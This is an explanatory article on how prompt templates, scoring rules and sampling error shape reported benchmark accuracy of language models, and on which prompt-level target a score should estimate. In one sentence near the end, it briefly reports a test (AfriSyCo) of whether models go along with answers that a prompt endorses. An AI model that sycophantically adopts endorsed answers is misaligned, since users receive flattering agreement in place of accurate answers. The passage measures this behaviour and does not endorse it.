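# Choosing the Best Prompt for Each Dataset and Model, and What the Choice Does to Reported Results

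## What an instruction is and how it enters a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions with known answers, together with software that sends the questions to a model and grades the replies. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a reply by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The benchmark score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and other people use them to decide which models to buy, study or treat as a possible risk.

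Benchmark questions reach the model inside a longer text called the prompt. The instruction is the part of the prompt that states the task and how to answer, for example "reply with a single letter". Wordings that mean the same thing can produce quite different scores. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on a task about homophones (words that sound alike) under four equivalent wordings, and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked first under one wording and last under another. A change in score when the prompt changes but the task does not is called prompt sensitivity.

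### From the dataset to the prompt

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. One question in the US foreign policy set is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is option A, that the crisis hurt support for the American economic model. The dataset stores this as a record with three fields: the question, the four options and the correct letter. The programmer who implemented MMLU for the paper on the LLaMA model showed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, how such a record becomes plain text. The question comes first, followed by the lettered options and then the word "Answer:".

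The conversion needs a prompt template, a fixed text and layout with gaps for the contents of each record. A minimal one might look like this:

```
Reply to this question with one letter only.

{question}
A. {option A}
B. {option B}
C. {option C}
D. {option D}
Answer:
```

The software fills the gaps, and the finished text is the prompt. The top line here is the instruction. (The border is a little blurry, since the closing "Answer:" also steers the reply.)

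Most people who run a benchmark never write a template. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, generates the A-to-D layout from the names of a dataset's fields and comes with published prompts for more than 60 benchmarks. Users get the default prompt unless they change it. Mizrahi and colleagues found that large benchmark collections typically use one template per task for every model.

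But different programs can have different defaults for the same benchmark. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the text that three programs produced for the financial-crisis question. Two opened with a line naming the subject, two put "Question:" before the question, and one put "Choices:" before the options. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports similar differences for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Of the four evaluation libraries it compared, two specify the exact form of the reply's last line, and one of those also includes an instruction to think step by step. A third puts its only instruction after the options.

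A template can also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the real question. A prompt is zero-shot if it has no demonstrations and few-shot if it has some, so "5-shot MMLU" means that five solved questions come before each test question. Demonstrations were nearly essential for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives 5-shot MMLU and 8-shot GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths problems) as the standard tests of that period, and dates the general move to zero-shot prompts for assistant models to early 2025.

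Using demonstrations adds further choices, including their order. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept five demonstrations and 1,000 MMLU questions fixed and changed only the order of the demonstrations. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders. The test covered one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it shows that order can greatly affect accuracy, but not how large the effect usually is.

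### From the model's output to a mark

The software now has to turn whatever the model computes into right or wrong. It can do this by likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the listed options and needs no written reply. Following the notation of Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, let $x$ be the prompt and let option $a_i$ consist of the tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$ The option's score is its log-likelihood,

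$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j}),$$

where $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the option's tokens before the $j$-th. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, and the question earns 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not.

What the options are depends on the template. If the prompt lists the answers with letters, the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In what Qian and colleagues call the cloze formulation, the prompt contains the question alone and the software scores the full text of each answer as a continuation. (They also test a hybrid, which lists the answers without letters and scores their full text.)

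Full-text scoring favors short answers because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. In an invented example, a two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −1.39 and beats a six-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7, which scores −2.14. Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, so the longer answer wins. Qian and colleagues instead divide by the number of characters, or subtract the answer's log-probability without the question to remove the advantage of common phrases.

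Likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced maths questions, therefore scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by their written replies, so it tests the two groups in somewhat different ways.

When the model gives a written reply, the software extracts the answer from the text, usually with a pattern-matching rule. The instruction has to request a format that the rule can match. Lambert shows an MMLU prompt that gives the exact wording of the required final sentence both before and after the question. If the reply ends differently, a correct answer can be marked wrong.

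Verma measured how much the answer-extraction rule affects the score by generating Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once and scoring them under three different rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up intermediate arithmetic. A new instruction can therefore raise a score by making answers easier to find, even if the model solves no more problems.

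The scoring method can also be incompatible with the template. On a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, Verma measured scores between 75.2% and 77.2% for Qwen3-14B with three compatible combinations of template and scoring method. A fourth combination gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the software read the letter probabilities at a position where the template did not reliably put the letter. A similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so there is no standard correction.

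The three MMLU programs that Hugging Face compared also scored answers differently. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a program from Stanford, required the correct letter to be the most probable of all tokens. The January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively, and Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so LLaMA-65B was ahead under the first two programs and Falcon-40B under the Harness. The programs also used different templates, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the template. Volunteers later rewrote the Harness version to match the original.

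Multiple choice is the easiest format to follow, but leading models are now mostly compared on other kinds of test. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes a main index that combines nine tests. None are multiple-choice, and several have the model carry out long tasks with software tools. The steps are still the same in these tests. In one of them, the instruction requires the model to submit its files through a particular command, and work submitted any other way scores zero.

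### True accuracy and its estimate

The last step is to average the marks. To say what the average estimates, some notation helps. Let $m$ be a model together with its generation settings, $d$ a dataset together with its marking rule, and $p$ a prompt template. Then $A(m,d,p)$ is the true accuracy: the probability that $m$, prompted with $p$, correctly answers a question drawn at random from the population of questions that $d$ represents. Nobody can observe this number. What an evaluator has is $n$ questions with marks $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, each 0 or 1, and their average

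$$\hat{A}(m,d,p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

A different draw of $n$ questions would have given a different average. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for marks of 0 and 1 it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, using the measured accuracy in place of the unknown $A$. For $A = 0.7$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/200} = 0.032$, or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a measured 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 64% to 76%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

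This is wide compared with many of the differences people care about. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures (the temperature sets how much randomness there is in picking tokens), the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, Epoch AI could not distinguish those differences from chance. At 77%, the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Comparing two instructions on the same questions helps, because the evaluator can analyse the difference on each question. Miller shows that this reduces the error when the model tends to score well on the same questions under both instructions.

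The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger population. Reading tests often break this assumption by attaching several questions to one passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Some evaluators also have no larger population in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. $A(m,d,p)$ is generalized accuracy. Few people care only about those 198 questions, but those who do face less uncertainty.

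The choice of questions in the average also matters. A development set contains labelled examples for choosing the prompt, and a test set contains labelled examples for reporting performance. The test set's average is an unbiased estimate of $A(m,d,p)$ only if the test set was not used to choose $p$. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for informal experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a 20% share leaves 200 for the final score, which gives the 3.2-point standard error from above.

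### Three instructions, two models, two datasets

The table below is a made-up example. Each entry is a true accuracy in percent, with no noise, and bold marks the best instruction in each row.

| Invented figures | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, model A | 72 | **74** | 70 |
| Dataset 1, model B | 71 | 60 | **79** |
| Dataset 2, model A | 55 | 50 | **58** |
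| Dataset 2, model B | 61 | **63** | 57 |

On dataset 1, instruction 2 is best for model A and instruction 3 is best for model B. On dataset 2, instruction 3 is best for model A and instruction 2 is best for model B. The best instruction therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. The best single instruction is instruction 3, which averages 66 over the four combinations of model and dataset, compared with 68.5 when the instruction is chosen separately for each. Using instruction 3 throughout loses 4 points for model A on dataset 1 and 6 points for model B on dataset 2.

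The choice of instruction also affects which model scores higher. On dataset 1, model A leads model B by 1 point with instruction 1 and by 14 with instruction 2, but trails by 9 with instruction 3. If each model is scored with its own best instruction, B wins by 79 to 74. If each model's scores are averaged over the three instructions, A wins by 72 to 70.

Two problems follow. One is to find the best prompt for each pair of model and dataset. Given a candidate pool $P$, the set of instructions under consideration, this means finding

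$$p^*(m,d) = \arg\max_{p \in P} A(m,d,p)$$

when only noisy estimates of $A$ are available and each one costs model calls and labelled examples. With 200 questions per cell, the 2-point gap between instructions 1 and 2 for model A on dataset 1 would be smaller than a single standard error.

The other problem is interpreting a score after somebody has picked $p$. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Even if model B's score of 79 were measured perfectly, it would describe the model under only one favourable instruction out of three.

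By 2023 researchers were studying how to find the best prompt, a problem they called "instruction selection". *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods for doing this.

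## Deciding what the reported score should mean

A company that builds a model into a product with one fixed prompt needs to know how well the model does under that prompt, while a developer who releases a model to the public needs to know how well it does under whatever people type. A score that measures one can be a poor guide to the other. NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy. That advice concerns the test questions, but it applies equally to prompts. The best-practice guide for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government bodies, likewise covers an evaluation's objectives before its protocol.

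### Six targets

The target is the quantity the score should estimate. In the table below, $P$ is the pool of plausible prompts, $p_0$ is the default prompt, and $w_p$ is the weight of prompt $p$ (the weights add up to 1 and are equal unless there is a reason to prefer some prompts). $F(x)$ is the share of prompts in $P$ whose accuracy is at most $x$, and $\hat{p}_b$ is the prompt that a tuning procedure returns with budget $b$.

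| Target | Formula | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | $A(m,d,p_0)$ | Someone comparing a model with earlier scores under the same prompt |
| Average | $\sum_{p \in P} w_p\,A(m,d,p)$ | A developer whose users will word the task in many ways |
| Quantile | $Q(q) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge q\}$ | Someone interested in users with a given level of skill or luck |
| Worst prompt | $\min_{p \in P} A(m,d,p)$ | Someone for whom one bad wording would be costly |
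| Best prompt | $\max_{p \in P} A(m,d,p)$ | Someone who will use one fixed prompt and can search thoroughly for it |
| Tuned prompt | $\mathbb{E}[A(m,d,\hat{p}_b)]$ | Someone who will search, but with limited time or money |

Here is what they give for dataset 1 in the invented example, with instruction 1 as the default and equal weights.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
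| Default prompt | 72 | 71 | A by 1 |
| Average | 72 | 70 | A by 2 |
| Median (50% quantile) | 72 | 71 | A by 1 |
| Worst prompt | 70 | 60 | A by 10 |
| Best prompt | 74 | 79 | B by 5 |
| Better of two random instructions | 73.3 | 76.3 | B by 3 |

All of these figures are exact, so more data would not settle the disagreement. We can't say which model is better until we decide what the score should measure.

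The score on the default prompt is the easiest target to measure, and people often read it as the average over prompts, though the two can be far apart. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on ten simple language tasks, the benchmark's own instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points. The default is probably more representative when there are few possible answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examined models that grade other models' output, found that the default prompt gave the same verdict as the plurality of prompts in 94.7% of cases with two possible verdicts. Agreement was much lower when there were more.

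### Maximum, average and a combination

The main study by Mizrahi and colleagues covered 39 tasks from three benchmarks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the original instructions, and annotators removed the incorrect rewrites. This left about 240 instructions per task for the benchmark LMENTRY and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. The other 14 tasks had 7 to 12 instructions each, which people wrote after the models were trained, so their training data could not have included them. The study tested 16 open models (11 on BIG-bench Hard), using 100 randomly chosen examples for each instruction on the 25 tasks with rewritten instructions. Including the four OpenAI models, it covered 20 models and about 6.5 million graded replies.

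The study proposes a different metric for each use. Maximum performance, $MaxP$, is the score of the best instruction, for developers who will put every user input into one fixed template. Average performance, $AvgP$, is the plain mean over instructions, which the paper recommends as standard practice for developers presenting a new model. The third metric is for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, such as a chatbot, where both matter. It starts from a saturation score, which is high when the best instruction is not much better than the average one:

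$$Sat = 1 - (MaxP - AvgP), \qquad CPS = Sat \cdot MaxP.$$

$CPS$ stands for combined performance score. On dataset 1 of the invented example, model A gets $0.98 \times 0.74 = 0.725$ and model B gets $0.91 \times 0.79 = 0.719$, so A is barely ahead.

A model's maximum performance across instructions can be far higher than its average. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first on maximum performance with 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Either model would have been usable with the right instruction, but probably not with one picked at random.

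The maximum and the average each describe a situation somebody could be in. $CPS$ is harder to interpret because it is not the accuracy that any user gets. It can also fall when the best prompt improves. If the average stays at 0.5, raising the maximum from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers $CPS$ from 0.56 to 0.54. $CPS$ may still be a reasonable way to shortlist models, but reporting the maximum and average gives the reader more information.

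Developers also use scores to track a model during training, and for this they want a score that rises steadily and is clearly above chance. Qian and colleagues compared a single prompt, the mean over prompts and the maximum over prompts on both criteria. The mean and the maximum both did better than the single prompt. The mean rose more steadily with training, while the maximum was further above the random baseline. Some of the maximum's advantage may be spurious, because even a model that only guesses tends to score above chance on its best prompt, an effect known as the winner's curse.

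It is less clear how much the choice of target matters today. The models in Mizrahi and colleagues' study are old, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported variation between templates to rigid scoring methods. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured MMLU accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompt variants. But the effect on an individual model can be larger than figures pooled over several models suggest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that act as judges, used three prompts and scored the judges by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight. In English, the best and worst prompts differed by only 1.0–1.5 points when averaged over judges. For a single judge in a single language, the average gap was 5.5–9.6 points.

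### Quantiles and worst cases

The maximum and minimum scores each depend on a single prompt. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the whole distribution of scores over a pool of prompts. Their method, PromptEval, uses only a small share of the model calls needed to test every prompt. They interpret the 5% quantile as low-end performance for a user unfamiliar with prompt writing, the 50% quantile as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

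These readings depend on which prompts are in the pool. About one prompt in twenty scores at or below the 5% quantile, so that quantile describes inexpert users only if their prompts would score near the bottom of this pool. A pool of light rewordings may contain no prompt that an expert would write, in which case its 95% quantile understates the score an expert could get. With three instructions, as in the invented example, the 5% and 95% quantiles are the worst and best scores.

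In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue for reporting the score from the worst prompt. They reason that ordinary users cannot be expected to master prompt writing, and that someone with a single query has no labelled examples to test alternatives on. They took a small set of varied user requests, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate averaged 29.18%, with 9.38% for the worst wordings and 54.86% for the best.

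These worst and best figures differ from the ones in the table of targets because Cao and colleagues take the worst wording for each request and then average, whereas the table takes the template with the lowest overall accuracy. Suppose a test has two questions, and each of two templates gets a different one right. Both templates score 50%, so the worst template's score is 50%. But each question has one wording that fails and one that succeeds, so the worst case by question is 0% and the best case is 100%. In general, the range by question is at least as wide as the range by template. It also widens as the evaluator adds paraphrases, so the figures mean little without the number of wordings.

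In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same approach for questions with known answers. They define a model's reliable capability as the share of questions it gets right under every wording, and its maximum capability as the share it gets right under at least one. Reliable capability is useful to anyone who needs consistent answers, but users cannot count on maximum capability, because if they don't know the answer, they cannot tell which wording produced the correct one.

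### What a limited search would find

The best prompt in a pool is also hard to find, since certainty would require unlimited test questions. The tuned-prompt target is the accuracy that a search of a stated size would deliver on fresh questions. In the invented example, with a budget of one random instruction, each model's expected score is its average, and model A leads by 2 points. With two different random instructions and perfect measurement, model B's better score is 71, 79 or 79, depending on the pair, which averages 76.3. The same calculation gives 73.3 for model A, so model B leads with a budget of two.

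The idea comes from work on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score after $n$ random trials, where validation data plays the role of a development set. If $\hat{F}(v)$ is the share of observed trials that scored at most $v$, and $\hat{F}(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$, the estimate is

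$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\max] = \sum_v v\,\left(\hat{F}(v)^n - \hat{F}(v^-)^n\right).$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of $n$ draws is exactly $v$, because all $n$ must score at most $v$ but not all can score less. On sentence sentiment classification, a simple logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better beyond that. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimator is biased, with errors that tend to be negative, and derived an unbiased one.

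Even the unbiased version estimates the best score on the validation data, which is usually higher than the chosen prompt's accuracy on fresh questions. *SEPO* (2026), a paper on a prompt optimizer, instead plots accuracy on held-out questions for the best prompt found after 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 scoring calls. Readers with large budgets can look up the accuracy for a budget like their own. According to *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the leading optimizers it reviews were all evaluated with hundreds to thousands of model calls, so someone with fifty calls can learn little from the published results about what to expect.

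### Which prompts count as plausible

Every target except the default and the tuned prompt is defined by reference to a pool of prompts, and the tuned prompt also depends on a pool when the search draws from one. One requirement is that the prompts in the pool set the same task. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) calls prompts intent-aligned if they are designed to elicit replies based on the same goal, intent or meaning. Messing more specifically requires the variants to share the task or grading criteria, the inserted benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. By this standard, an evaluator should report "answer directly" and "think step by step" as separate conditions rather than average them together. Separating them is sensible for measuring sensitivity to wording, but someone looking for the best prompt would want both in the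 pool.

Researchers have used both annotators and models to check automatically generated paraphrases. Annotators for Mizrahi and colleagues accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY and about 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) had two models compare the wordings of 48 prompts, and added four controls whose meaning had changed. The models accepted all 48 prompts and rejected all four controls. Without such controls, a perfect acceptance rate could mean that the checker accepts everything.

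Mistakes here may not matter much for rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues found almost the same order of models before and after removing the bad paraphrases, except on one task. The level of the scores is another matter. Faghih and colleagues reworded the test questions themselves, and on GSM8K all 13 of their models did worse on average over the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Their paraphrases had passed a filter for excessive overlap with the original, a check by a language model and a test that each version implied the other. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. But if a few percent of the paraphrases changed a maths problem while the answer key stayed the same, that alone could explain a good part of a 5-point drop. (Faghih and colleagues report that stricter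 checking left their conclusions unchanged.)

A pool of prompts can pass all these checks and still not resemble what any real users write. Cao and colleagues admit only fluent paraphrases, while Chatterjee and colleagues include spelling errors like those real users make. The mix of variations largely determines how sensitive a model appears. Chatterjee and colleagues' sensitivity index measures how much the log-probability per token of a reply changes when another version of the prompt replaces the original. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, it was 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for changes of template.

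The number of near-duplicate prompts in the pool also affects the average. If somebody adds two rewordings of instruction 3 to the invented pool, and each model scores the same on them as on the original, model A's average on dataset 1 falls from 72 to 71.2 and model B's rises from 70 to 73.6. B now leads, although every prompt is valid. Equal weights are right only if the pool resembles the prompts that people will use. Otherwise the evaluator needs usage data to set the weights $w_p$.

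Once the pool is settled, an evaluator can treat the tested prompts as a random sample from it, as Messing does. Reduced to questions and prompts, Messing's formula for the variance of the estimated average is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{qp}^2}{nk},$$

for $n$ questions and $k$ prompts. The three numerators measure how much scores vary between questions, between prompts, and because some prompts suit some questions. Adding questions does nothing to the middle term. For model B on dataset 1, the standard deviation over the three original instructions is 7.8 points, so a single random instruction typically misses the average by about that much, however long the test.

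Usage data is also hard to interpret because people change their prompts in response to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example about writing emails. Two models each produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but for difficult requests the new model does so 70% of the time and the old model 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next. Over two rounds, the new model has a lower success rate than the old one (81.1% compared with 86.7%), even though it is at least as good on both kinds of request.

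Li distinguishes comparing models on a common set of prompts from comparing them on the prompts users write for each model. Benchmarks estimate the first comparison, and live tests that randomly assign users to models estimate the second. The two are guaranteed to rank the models the same way if the difference between the models on common prompts is large enough relative to how much users' prompts shift and how much the new model's performance varies across prompts.

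## Why the best instruction differs between models and datasets

The best instruction differs between models and datasets partly because an instruction can score highest merely by making a model's replies easier to mark. Researchers have tested this effect directly, and it explains a large part of the variation reported in older work.

### How much comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* scored seven models in two ways on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differed in wording, in how they requested the answer and, for multiple choice, in whether letters or numbers labelled the options. The first scoring method was conventional, using likelihood scoring for multiple choice and matching rules for most other questions. In the second, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and judged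 whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The paper measures agreement between two templates with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two templates. The same order gives 1 and the reverse order gives −1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the mean over all pairs of templates for the same four open models was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbors already lowers $\rho$ to 0.8, so 0.92 means that most pairs of templates produced the same order. Two of the models, Ministral and Llama-3.1, averaged 83.5% and 82.6%, so an occasional swap between them is no surprise.

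Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates with likelihood scoring. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The paper's text also gives the judged scores a range of 17 points, which conflicts with that figure, because 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.4.) Guessing would score 25%, so the worst templates probably caused the kind of mismatch with the scoring method that Verma found on MMLU. The judge also stabilized older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

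I think the result is convincing for average scores on easy multiple-choice tests, but it has limits.

The comparison changes both the scoring method and the form of the reply, since only the judge reads a written reply. Some of the added stability may therefore come from letting the model write. A good scoring rule can also be as stable as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and the mean rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. So the problem is with particular scoring rules, not rule-based scoring in general.

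A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Three annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per dataset under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 86% of the questions were either all right or all wrong across the templates. The figure was 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA answers came from Gemma-2, a small model that probably guessed on many of these graduate-level questions. A guess can change for almost any reason. Even with the judge, the mean rank correlation for the four open models on GPQA was only 0.50.

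Finally, a judge marks answers correct despite format errors that matter in use. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example where the instruction asks for a diagnosis in a structured format, under the key "answer". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, the model still gave the right diagnosis but put it under the key "My answer is". A judge would accept this, but a hospital program looking for "answer" would find nothing. The reply should therefore count as a failure when the goal is to build such a program, but not when it is to study medical knowledge.

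### What sensitivity remains

The broadest recent test is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to keep the correct answer the same, and ran two commercial models from 2025 and six open ones. The changes fall into four groups:

- word-level noise, such as typos, missing small words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end
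- added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases of the question by GPT-4o

The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks, without demonstrations.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
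| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which fits the finding in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rewording matters less than people thought. Typos and missing words hurt every model. The added-text column is the most relevant to choosing an instruction, because a prompt writer might well include a persona. The added text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 14.8 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.0 point, but barely changed Qwen3-8B's. A single change also altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases.

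Scoring probably explains some of these losses too. Romanou and colleagues counted only answers that the model placed inside a specified tag. With demonstrations in the prompt, adding quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below what guessing would give, so many replies probably had no answer inside the tag. GPT-5's score fell by at least 3.5 points with each of the 12 changes other than padding, even extra spaces around punctuation. With only one run per condition, something other than the wording may have differed between the runs.

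Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the prompt. If $a_i$ is the share of prompt variants under which a model gets question $i$ right, the variance of its marks splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(a_i)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_i\,[a_i(1-a_i)]}_{\text{prompt variants}}.$$

A question adds nothing to the second part if it is always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, and it adds the most if it is answered correctly half the time. The second part made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt because they also include random differences between runs.

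*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of changing templates by keeping the template and the order of the options fixed and rewording only the question. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 medical questions. Automatic checks and a clinician removed those that changed the meaning, which left 1,761. The study compared the probabilities that 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters assigned to the answer letters.

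Depending on the model and dataset, 7–17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15–37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes, while expanding abbreviations had little effect. Part of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. On one dataset, rewording changed whether Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 20% of the questions with compression and 12% without it. The models are small, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best current models behave.

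Unreadable answers and random variation cannot explain all the differences between prompts. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests whether models go along with answers that the prompt endorses. In a check in the Ghanaian language Twi, a paraphrase lowered the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%, although the software could read all 48 answers. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from identical experimental data. Some models gave very different lists for two similar wordings, even though each wording produced nearly the same list every time.

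### Why the best instruction depends on the dataset

According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the mechanism behind prompt sensitivity is still poorly understood. But several possible causes can be tested, some with arithmetic alone.

One reason the best instruction differs is that the same instruction can help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA-Diamond question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy under these two prompts differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole dataset the differences nearly cancelled, and only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts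 was statistically significant.

These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but gaps of 60 points over 100 attempts are far too large to be explained by chance, even after selecting the extremes. Nobody knows why politeness affected the answers to those questions as it did. Meincke and colleagues conclude that politeness is not a generally useful technique, which seems right. Their results also give no way to predict which questions it will help with.

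If the effects follow the type of question, the mix of questions determines which instruction wins. Suppose, in an invented case, that an extra line in the instruction gains 10 points on calculation questions and loses 5 on recall questions. On a dataset in which a share $r$ of the questions are calculations, the line changes accuracy by

$$10r - 5(1-r) = 15r - 5$$

points. It helps only if more than a third of the questions are calculations.

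How much an instruction helps also depends on the passing standard. When Meincke and colleagues removed the line specifying the answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right on most attempts hardly changed. The line therefore matters much more to someone who needs the same correct answer every time than to someone who takes a majority vote.

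#### Ambiguity and detail

One tested cause is ambiguity about the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared prompts with clear instructions to minimal ones that left out the instructions, the list of permitted labels or both. The minimal prompts gave lower and more variable performance, plausibly because a model that has to infer the task from a few words can infer a different task when the words change. Adding demonstrations reduced the problem, as did calibration, which corrects the label probabilities.

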